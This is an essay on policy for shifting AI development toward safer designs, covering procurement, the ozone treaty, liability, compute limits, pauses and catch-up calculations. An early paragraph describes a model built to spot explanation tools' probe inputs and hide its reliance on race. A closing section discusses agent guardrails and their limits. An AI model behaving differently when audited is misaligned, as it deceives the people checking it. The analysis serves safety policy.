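When few products meet a requirement, agencies soon grant exceptions, as happened with Ada and the Orange Book. For high-impact AI, US agencies now have to track their waivers, report them to OMB and publish them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Publication lets outsiders see when exceptions have become routine. Waivers should also expire, so that agencies have to check whether a suitable product has appeared.

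False explanations are harder to notice. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that two popular explanation tools can be fooled. The tools explain a model by feeding it many altered versions of a case, which often look unlike any real person, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The researchers built a model that judged real people by race but detected these artificial cases and used harmless features for them instead, so the tools often pointed to the harmless features. Few suppliers would do this deliberately, but an explanation tool can also be wrong about a model that wasn't designed to fool it.

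A buyer can test explanations on real records. If the system gives a missed payment as the main reason for a refusal, the buyer can remove the missed payment and run the case again. If the score hardly changes, that suggests the explanation is wrong. This test takes little effort, but it can mislead when two facts matter only in combination.

Rudin has proposed forbidding opaque models in some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. A buyer could easily include this requirement in a tender, and would then learn before signing how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable model. Suppliers of opaque models would have little reason to make the interpretable methods perform well, so the buyer should commission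 the comparison from someone else.

Political criteria can displace safety criteria. Early in 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to a dispute in which the Defense Department reportedly insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Baker Botts's *GSA’s New AI Clause* explains that an early draft of the GSA's AI contract clause would have given the government a licence to use suppliers' AI for any lawful purpose and overridden their safety policies. Suppliers would have had less reason to build in limits. By June the GSA had withdrawn the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

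Large technology companies also objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in the revised draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause mostly drops the phrase and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, so a later administration could use the same power for serious safety tests or for new political ones. OMB's memorandum on the principles expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and a new design can easily take longer than that to develop. Criteria shared by several countries or passed by a legislature would give developers a better reason to start work on one.

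### Buying tools instead of chatbots

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues make the most direct recent proposal to use procurement against the dominant approach. They want public bodies, schools and health services to favour task-specific systems by requiring transparency, interpretability and a good fit with existing work. They worry mainly about how general chatbots affect people's skills, jobs and independence, and much less about systems that pursue unintended aims.

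Their argument is persuasive where a narrow product has a clear purpose. They point out that mental-health chatbots can offer limited benefits when developers keep them narrow, base them on established therapy and test them under controlled conditions. General assistants that give similar advice usually have not been tested this way for that purpose, so a clinic that bought only tested products would have good reason to choose a narrow chatbot.

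Moving away from chat may not change the underlying technology. Ghosh and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Design and Google's NotebookLM as steps in the right direction, because users work on a canvas or with their own documents instead of only chatting. But both products run on general models. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that non-conversational systems avoid opacity by design, although AlphaFold, one of their examples of a specialised system, is an opaque neural network. They do recognise that task-specific tools would reproduce many existing harms if those tools depended on the same few suppliers of computing power, and they call for public investment in alternatives.

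A tender could specify what the product must be unable to do. A school authority that wants software to assess reading could have testers try to make each product write an essay or a computer program. A general model behind a simple form might fail, because the right input could bring out its other abilities. A system trained only to assess reading would pass because it lacks those abilities. This performance standard would favour narrow designs without prescribing one. It would be useless to an office that answers letters on every subject, because probably no product that could do the job would pass.

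## Must the dominant approach be restricted as well?

Research grants and public purchasing help a new technology without restricting the established one. Kivimaa and Kern (2016), in *Creative destruction or mere niche support?*, argue that a transition needs both this support and government pressure on the established technology. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new products succeed partly by making old ones obsolete.

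Kivimaa and Kern sort policies by their effect. Seven of their categories support newcomers, by spreading knowledge, creating markets, improving price and performance, encouraging experiments, supplying money and skills, building legitimacy, and guiding the search for new technology. The other four weaken the regime. In *Creative Destruction or Mere Niche Creation?* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, they counted national policies for saving energy in Finland and the UK:

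| Pressure on the regime | Example | Finland | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control policies | Carbon trading, energy standards for buildings | 9 | 16 |
| Major changes in the rules | The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 | 1 | 1 |
| Less support for dominant technologies | The EU's ban on incandescent light bulbs | 4 | 1 |
| New networks and key actors | Seats for newcomers on advisory councils | 0 | 0 |

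Of the 64 relevant policies found in Finland and the 72 found in the UK, at most about a quarter put pressure on the regime. Policies that do so are politically difficult. Finland decided in 2012 to reduce a tax break for work travel, then cancelled the decision after protests from interested groups.

The counts show that these policies are rare, but not that a transition needs them. Kivimaa and Kern acknowledge that their method provides little evidence about how effective the policies are. Rust spread even though nobody restricted C, because its users gave up little by switching. The argument for restricting the dominant technology is stronger where the safer one will keep performing worse.

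### The ozone treaty came before most of the substitutes

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Spray cans had cheap alternatives, such as pumps, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols by 1978.

Replacing the chemicals in refrigerators was harder. By the late 1970s, scientists at DuPont, the largest producer, had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). When the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding the work. One of its executives later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

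The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the threat. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs and face less competition, so a limit would create a profitable market that could not otherwise exist. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. CFC production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

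People still disagree about whether the substitutes came first. Dialogue Earth argues that they made the treaty possible, noting that DuPont patented a process for making the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980. Grist (2011) argues that the threat of regulation drove the research. It traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper that repeated what executives at a British competitor had told its authors.

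The best evidence comes from *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), which counts patents and scientific articles that mention 14 candidate substitutes. There were few before 1987, and their number was not growing. Patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent, relative to those for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A more cautious method put the increases at 135 and 180 per cent. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty, but patenting increased gradually. Chemists already knew the molecules, but it was therefore mostly after the treaty that companies turned them into usable products.

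The treaty's first target was modest enough that companies could begin by recycling CFCs and wasting less while they developed substitutes. Buyers hardly noticed the higher prices, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to the United States at about $21 billion, far less than the value of the skin cancers the treaty would prevent. California's vehicle mandate also came before a good substitute existed, but its regulators had to back down because a good car battery would take much longer to develop. Many CFC substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce their use as well.

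### The bulb ban came after a poor substitute and before a cheap good one

An incandescent bulb turns only about 5 per cent of its electricity into light. The European Union adopted a rule against such bulbs in March 2009 and phased out their sale between September 2009 and September 2012. Compact fluorescent bulbs had been on sale since 1980, but many people disliked their light and the time they took to brighten.

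Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were better, and they were already improving because manufacturers sold them for indicator lights and phone screens, much as sales of camcorders and laptops funded better batteries. In 2012, an LED bulb as bright as a 60-watt incandescent cost about $50 in the United States. A year later, one manufacturer sold a similar bulb for about $13.

At that price the ban cost households very little. A 60-watt bulb lit for 1,000 hours a year uses 60 kilowatt-hours, and a 9-watt LED uses 9. At €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the LED saves about €10 a year and pays for itself in little more than a year. The ban probably made people switch sooner, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the fall in price, which had begun before the ban.

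The European rule set a minimum efficiency without naming a technology. Halogen bulbs, a slightly more efficient type of incandescent bulb, met the early standards, and many people bought them instead. They stayed on sale until the EU raised the standard in 2018. A rule for AI could have the same weakness if a company can keep selling an agent by reducing its abilities to just below a threshold.

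### Making developers pay for accidents

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes heavier liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, while developers of narrower or weaker systems would pay only if they were at fault.

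Suppose a general-purpose agent is worth $100,000 a year to a factory, and a narrow controller is worth $90,000. Each year the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 million accident, and the controller has a 1-in-10,000 chance. If suppliers pay for every accident and pass on the cost, the agent's net value is $80,000 and the controller's is $88,000, so the factory buys the controller. But a supplier may go bankrupt before it has paid in full. If each supplier can pay only $5 million, the agent's net value is $95,000 and the controller's is $89,500, so the factory buys the agent.

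This is the main objection to relying on liability, and it is most serious for the worst accidents, which no company could pay for. In reply, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes requiring insurance and letting courts award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that companies pay for some of the risk in advance. This works only if disasters usually follow smaller accidents of the same kind.

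### Limiting computing power

Aguirre would also cap the computation a developer may use to train one model at $10^{27}$ operations. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one version, in which companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

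Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation, because each year developers can get a more capable model from the same amount. Supporters reply that governments can lower the limit as methods improve, and that computing power is much easier to measure than danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block particular models that present an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also supports that power, but expects the judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is still weak.

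### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Narrow tools for science and medicine would remain legal. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

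In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can build AI safely, it will bring great benefits, and authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States will probably need an international agreement in any case. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

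The ozone treaty's trade restrictions show that an agreement can make it expensive for countries to stay out. But the treaty's members replaced a cheap chemical with a more expensive one that did the same job, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence would require countries to give up an advantage they may consider decisive.

### What slowing has meant so far

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the announcement. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No safety incident had prompted it. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more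 than a few months apart.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to improve security, but it gives competing designs almost no time to catch up.

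Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
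| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent confirmation.

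The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Many people in the industry also want stronger limits on the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such limits.

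### When does buying time reduce risk?

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways to learn whether a technology is dangerous. People can scale it up and see what happens, or keep it at its present scale and wait for side effects to appear. In their model, scaling up is risky because it can't be reversed, and waiting delays the benefits.

Their speed limit caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. The limit also avoids a serious weakness of California's original targets, because the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. The result holds if researchers can make the technology safer over time. But the proof establishes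 only the best form of rule, not how fast AI should advance.

Gan looks more closely at what the extra time must achieve. In that model, the risk of catastrophe per month is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising. The first term, $h$, is the danger of operating the current model, and it accumulates every month. The second is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both.

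Slowing down without learning anything therefore increases the total risk, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk, half of it from operating the models. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$ for a total hazard $H$, so this risk corresponds to a total hazard of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. At half the speed and with no extra safety knowledge, the hazard would be 2.08 and the risk about 88 per cent.

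A pause helps if the knowledge it produces removes more later risk than the pause adds. If a month of safety research removes a share $\sigma$ of all later hazard, a short pause reduces risk when

$$\sigma H > h$$

where $H$ is the hazard still to come. At the start of Gan's scenario, $\sigma$ is about 0.086, $H$ is 1.39 and $h$ is 0.002, so a month removes about 0.12 and adds 0.002. Near the end, $h$ is about 0.6 and little hazard remains, so a pause makes things worse. This last result depends on the assumption that the danger ends once AI can outperform top experts at nearly everything.

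Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a competitor's progress allows a further 12, so 30 months are available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, it alone would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

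One policy that can keep them is to spend a year only on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The risk falls to 8 per cent even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed. However, customers would get no service from the company for 30 months.

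These inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 per cent figure, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match the project's view that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40 per cent. The condition for a useful pause is more reliable than the resulting percentages.

### Which restrictions would favour safer designs?

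Gan's model contains only one kind of AI, so it can't show whether a restriction would help a different kind catch up. That depends on which designs the restriction leaves alone:

| Restriction | What it leaves alone | Effect on the safer designs' position |
|---|---|---|
| Liability that rises with autonomy, generality and capability | Narrow systems and predictors that don't act | Improves at once, if suppliers can pay |
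| Limit on training computation | Small models of any design | Improves for narrow systems, but not for large safer models |
| Waiting period | Research that doesn't use the newest models | Improves slightly |
| Delay by one company | Every other company | Hardly changes |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Today's agents and everything weaker | Changes little now, but stops the gap from growing indefinitely |

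Limits on computation can even hinder safer designs. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt, would forbid training with more than $10^{24}$ operations. AlphaFold 2 needed less than a hundredth of that, but weight-sparse language models need so much extra computation that one trained at the limit would only match an ordinary model trained with $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. A full-sized Scientist AI would face the same limit as a general-purpose agent.

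Governments could exempt the safer designs, but they would need a reliable way to recognise them. Establishing that a large model is only a predictor, and will stay one, is much harder than testing a refrigerator for CFCs. Narrow systems are the easiest to exempt because testers can check what these systems cannot do.

Halting progress on the dominant approach could save a great deal of public money if the safer design had a workable exemption. In the earlier learning-curve example, the subsidy needed to catch up rose from $30 billion to $146 billion when the rival's price halved. A general slowdown without an exemption would not save this money, because it would hold back the safer design too.

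A restriction on a single use, such as Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models where readable ones perform equally well, would most resemble the lighting rule. Regulators would not need to define superintelligence or reach an agreement with China, and buyers would already have an alternative.

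## Do the conditions behind past successes hold for AI?

Governments supported hydrogen cars and pebble-bed reactors as well as solar panels and battery cars, but only the panels and the battery cars reached ordinary buyers in large numbers. The technologies that succeeded had most of these advantages:

1. The performance gap could close. Solar cells and batteries kept getting cheaper, whereas a pebble-bed reactor will always need a large vessel for its output.
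2. Some early users wanted what the technology offered. Ideally they valued the safer property itself, like the households that bought solar panels to help the environment.
3. Repeated use improved it. Danish turbine makers could correct a fault in the next model.
4. Another industry helped. Buyers of camcorders and laptops paid for the early development of the car battery.
5. Protection lasted. Norway's tax exemptions were still in place when good electric cars arrived.
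6. Governments put pressure on the incumbent, as Norway did with its taxes on petrol cars.

A technology can succeed without all six. Rust spread although nobody restricted C, for example. The conditions also come from a few cases with striking outcomes, so they may leave out something that mattered. The four kinds of safer AI meet them to different degrees:

| Condition | Interpretable models | Narrow systems | Non-agentic predictors | Verified systems |
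|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap can close | Yes for tables of data; doubtful for language, where fully readable models need far more computation | Yes for special data, such as protein structures; doubtful where the knowledge is in text | Unknown, because nobody has trained one at scale | Yes for small programs; unlikely for large neural networks |
| Early users value the safer property | Yes: lenders and hospitals that have to justify decisions | Partly: laboratories use AlphaFold mainly for its accuracy | Perhaps: companies that want to check their agents | Yes: defence, aviation and security software |
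| Use improves it | Yes, slowly, as specialists find errors in the graphs | Yes, within one field | Partly: new records help later versions, but training can't reward the effects of answers | Yes: each proof can add to a shared library |
| Another industry helps | Little: specialists have to check each model themselves | Yes: chips and methods from the dominant approach | Yes: chips and methods from the dominant approach | Yes: general models write the proofs |
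| Protection lasts | Yes in credit, where lenders have had to explain refusals for fifty years | Uncertain: many buyers could switch to a general assistant | Uncertain: large grants, but no guaranteed customers | Uncertain: ARIA's programme ends in 2027 |
| Pressure on the incumbent | Some: European duties on high-risk systems, now postponed | Little: liability that rises with generality is only a proposal | Little, and a limit on computation would restrict it too | Little: few buyers have to ask for a proof |

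Interpretable and narrow systems do best in fields where people already use them, but in most of those fields they barely compete with the dominant approach. For example, a points table for loans doesn't compete with an agent that runs a company's computers. A non-agentic predictor could compete with agents in research, but it meets the fewest conditions so far.

Safer AI also gets less help from disinterested industries than electric cars did. Camcorder makers had no stake in whether electric cars replaced petrol ones, but most of the help for safer AI comes from the industry it would replace. That help is still useful because anyone can rent chips and general models, but the rental fees fund the next generation of the dominant approach.

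### How fast would a safer design have to improve?

Solar manufacturers had decades to catch up with coal power, which was improving slowly. The dominant approach to AI is improving much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the same task. On mostly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A design two years behind is therefore behind by a factor of

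$$2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$$

When the leading public models can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, a design two years behind can complete tasks that take about 16 minutes.

Suppose the safer design starts $L$ years behind and improves each year by as much as the leading models improve in $r$ years. The gap after $t$ years is $L - (r-1)t$, so the design catches up after

$$t = \frac{L}{r-1}$$

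years. If $r$ is 1 or less, it never does. For a design that starts two years behind:

| $r$ | Years to catch up | Progress the design has to make, in years of progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 or less | Never | – |

A follower can have an $r$ above 1 because it knows which methods worked for the leader and doesn't have to repeat the failures. But the leader usually has far more money and engineers, and public programmes for alternative designs are tiny by comparison.

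Some designs would have an $r$ of exactly 1. A design that needed twice as much computation as an ordinary model, but benefited equally from every new chip and training method, would stay the same number of months behind forever. Scientist AI might turn out this way, since Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. If it lagged by six months, it would complete tasks about a third as long as those the leading models could complete. A temporary subsidy wouldn't eliminate the lag, but a lasting rule or charge could make it acceptable to buyers.

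### Limits of the calculation

The model assumes that every buyer wants the most capable system available, but many jobs need only a fixed level of ability. If a job requires what the leading agents can do today, a design two years behind ($L = 2$) can do it after $L/r$ years, which is four years at an $r$ of 0.5, even though the design never catches up with the leaders. Buyers may still prefer the better agents available by then, unless the safer design offers something they value more.

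The factor of 100 is also only approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent change either way would put the factor for a two-year lag between about 67 and 170. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

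The difficulty of multiplying task length by a given factor also depends on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safer design with a 16-minute horizon could progress quickly at first and then slow sharply, which might mislead a funder who extrapolated from the first year.

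The doubling time can also change. METR previously estimated it at 7 months, a pace at which a two-year lag amounts to a factor of only about 11. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Other abilities are improving more slowly. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of task models can complete without writing down their reasoning has doubled roughly every year. At that rate, a model two years behind could complete tasks only about a quarter as long. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check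 the answers, but cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Everyday work inside AI companies is also harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On the extrapolated trend, AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80 per cent success rate in September 2026. OpenAI's estimate for real work is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less. If progress on messy work is this slow, a safer design has more time to become useful there, although such work will probably be difficult for it too.

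### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel doubt that steering AI towards a different paradigm is a good use of effort. Greenblatt thinks it would be very hard to make the alternative competitive enough and that other approaches are more likely to work. Gietelink Oldenziel extends the argument to any harmful technology that is very useful to its users. He would rather reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, regulate the technology, or deploy an existing competitive alternative than develop a new and slightly less competitive substitute. He argues that developing a substitute appeals to people partly because it exaggerates how much influence they have.

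Gietelink Oldenziel accepts that new technologies sometimes remove a harm. Plastic billiard balls helped save elephants, but mainly because plastic was much cheaper than ivory. He considers solar power the best example of deliberate steering, yet it supplies only a small part of the world's energy, and he suspects that subsidies contributed little to its success. He thinks solutions like nuclear fission and geoengineering (altering the climate directly) have a better record.

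Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI risk, replied that the strategy seems to have worked quite well for energy. He said that solar and wind power had grown enormously and, with better batteries, would probably replace much of the remaining fossil fuel production in the long run. He cited a renewable share of about 40 per cent in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that this was a share of Europe's electricity, while he had meant all the energy the world uses.

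Both were right about their own figures, and the trend since then favours Habryka. In April 2026, wind and solar produced more of the world's electricity than gas for the first time, according to the headline *In a first, wind and solar generated more power than gas globally*. But fossil fuels still supply most of the world's total energy.

Gietelink Oldenziel's suspicion of subsidies is the weakest part of the argument. Kavlak and colleagues traced a large share of the fall in solar costs to policies that enlarged the market, and electric cars did far better in Norway than the same models did in Germany. His preferred solutions, fission and geoengineering, don't have a clearly better record. Fission supplies a great deal of low-carbon electricity, but nobody has used geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate.

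Regulation and the development of substitutes can also support each other. Companies developed most CFC substitutes after governments agreed to restrict CFCs, and governments could then ban them because the substitutes worked. A government that spends nothing on safer AI designs may find it harder to regulate the dominant approach later, because users would have nothing to switch to.

His point about competitiveness is much stronger. Solar power and battery cars spread widely once they were no longer much worse or more expensive for the buyer, either because the technology improved or because taxes changed the price. No case in the record suggests that most users will choose a much worse product because it is safer for other people.

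The argument about where to spend limited effort also still holds, because it depends on the chance of success. Suppose a government could reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point by spending a sum of money on safeguards. Spending the same sum on a substitute would reduce the risk by 20 points if the substitute spread in time, and by nothing otherwise. The substitute is the better choice only if its chance of spreading in time is above 5 per cent. For a rival to general-purpose agents, even 5 per cent looks optimistic given the catch-up calculation, unless those agents are restricted. A narrow system in a hospital is much more likely to succeed, but it would reduce catastrophic risk far less.

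Another reason to fund some alternatives is that safeguards might stop working. If money for safeguards already has diminishing returns, a small programme of alternatives is reasonable insurance. It could measure performance gaps cheaply and stop funding designs whose gaps don't shrink.

### When the incumbent borrows from the niche

Researchers in a protected niche usually publish their results, so developers of the dominant approach can read them. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this problem was unavoidable. In a 1955 essay quoted in Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he argued that nobody can keep useful techniques apart from harmful ones for long. He expected military secrecy to last perhaps five years, and any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within ten. Clancy replies that several years of separation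 could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

The catch-up model can include this leakage. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the safer design's progress also improves the dominant approach. The time to catch up becomes

$$t = \frac{L}{r(1-\lambda) - 1}$$

With a two-year lag and an $r$ of 1.5, the safer design catches up in 4 years without leakage and in 10 years if a fifth of its progress leaks. If a third leaks, it never catches up.

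How much this matters depends on which advances spread to other designs. If general assistants adopted Guide Labs' concept layer, they would become somewhat easier to interpret, which is a benefit even if it removes the reason to buy a separate product. But a method that lets models learn from a tenth of the data makes every design more capable, including the riskiest. A correction to a pneumonia model hardly helps an agent. A funder who wants a different design to lead should therefore prefer work that loses most of its value outside that design.

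Secrecy would reduce leakage, but it would also stop outsiders from testing whether the design is safe, and the projects in a niche would learn less from one another.

### Could AI researchers close the gap?

AI does a growing share of AI research, and it could also work on alternatives to the dominant approach. The best evidence of how much it speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably explains most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check how METR reached these conclusions.

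Automation helps an alternative catch up only if the alternative gets enough of it. Suppose that, before automation, a safer design is two years behind the frontier and improving 1.5 times as fast. It would catch up in four years. If AI then doubles the speed of the frontier alone, the frontier improves faster than the design and the gap grows. If AI doubles the speed of both, the design catches up in two years. Sharing the tools equally would therefore help the safer design, provided it was already gaining.

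The leading companies can use their most capable models before anyone else, and they have far more computing power to run AI systems as researchers and test their ideas. A government could partly offset these advantages by reserving computing time for alternative designs and negotiating early access to new models.

AI also helps most where software can check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An older post, *LLMs for Alignment Research*, describes a wider gap, with models that helped with programming but were useless for technical work on AI safety.

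Verified software should therefore gain the most from automated research, because a proof checker can score every attempt. Interpretable models gain somewhat less, since software can measure their accuracy but people have to judge whether the graphs make sense. For Scientist AI, models could write the training code and label records, but researchers would still have to decide whether the labels were right and the safety argument was sound. If existing models label billions of records, their mistakes could also carry over into Scientist AI.

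This makes some early research on distant alternatives more valuable than it looks. If people define the problem and write down a partial theory, AI systems can later build on that work, even if people would have needed decades to turn the theory into a product. The benefit depends on having time to use AI this way before the dominant approach becomes too dangerous or too entrenched.

### Rival states

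A country that adopts a safer but less capable design is at a disadvantage if its rivals keep the dominant approach. Armies and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to accept even a six-month lag. But the effect depends on the kind of harm the design prevents.

Some harms fall mostly on the country where the AI is used. If a country replaces opaque models in its hospitals, its own patients benefit, whatever other countries do. Software with fewer flaws is useful even if rivals do the opposite, because it resists attacks by their agents. A country therefore has good reason to adopt such designs without an agreement with other countries.

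Loss of control over a very capable agent is different, because an agent built in one country could cause harm worldwide. A country that switched to non-agentic systems would remove only its own contribution to that risk, and it might lose influence over how others build agents. Replacing the dominant approach therefore requires either an international agreement or a substitute good enough that rivals want it for themselves. China supported solar panels and electric cars, which other countries had developed earlier, because it saw industries it could lead. A safer AI design would spread across borders in the same way only if its performance penalty became very small.

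### Replacing agents or adding a component

Safer designs can also enter the market as parts of systems built with the dominant approach. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe non-agentic guardrails as a pragmatic way to manage the risk from very capable agents if society decides to build them anyway. Verified software can also help by limiting which computers, files or switches an agent can reach.

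A component such as a guardrail meets more of the six conditions than a full replacement does. Companies that use agents are ready customers, they can start with one task, and frequent use exposes faults. The component doesn't have to do the agent's job. Rivals don't need to agree to anything, because a company may buy a guardrail just to avoid expensive mistakes.

A guardrail still has to keep up with the agent. A guardrail two years behind would have to judge plans for tasks about 100 times longer than those it could complete itself. Judging a plan is often easier than making one, but it is uncertain how much easier it is for very long tasks. A small proof checker avoids this problem because it can check a proof written by a much more capable system, but it can only enforce rules that someone has managed to state mathematically.

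A guardrail also leaves the agents unchanged, so they could still have unintended aims. The design Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 would protect only against the harms people had specified. Anyone with a copy of an agent could run it without the guardrail.

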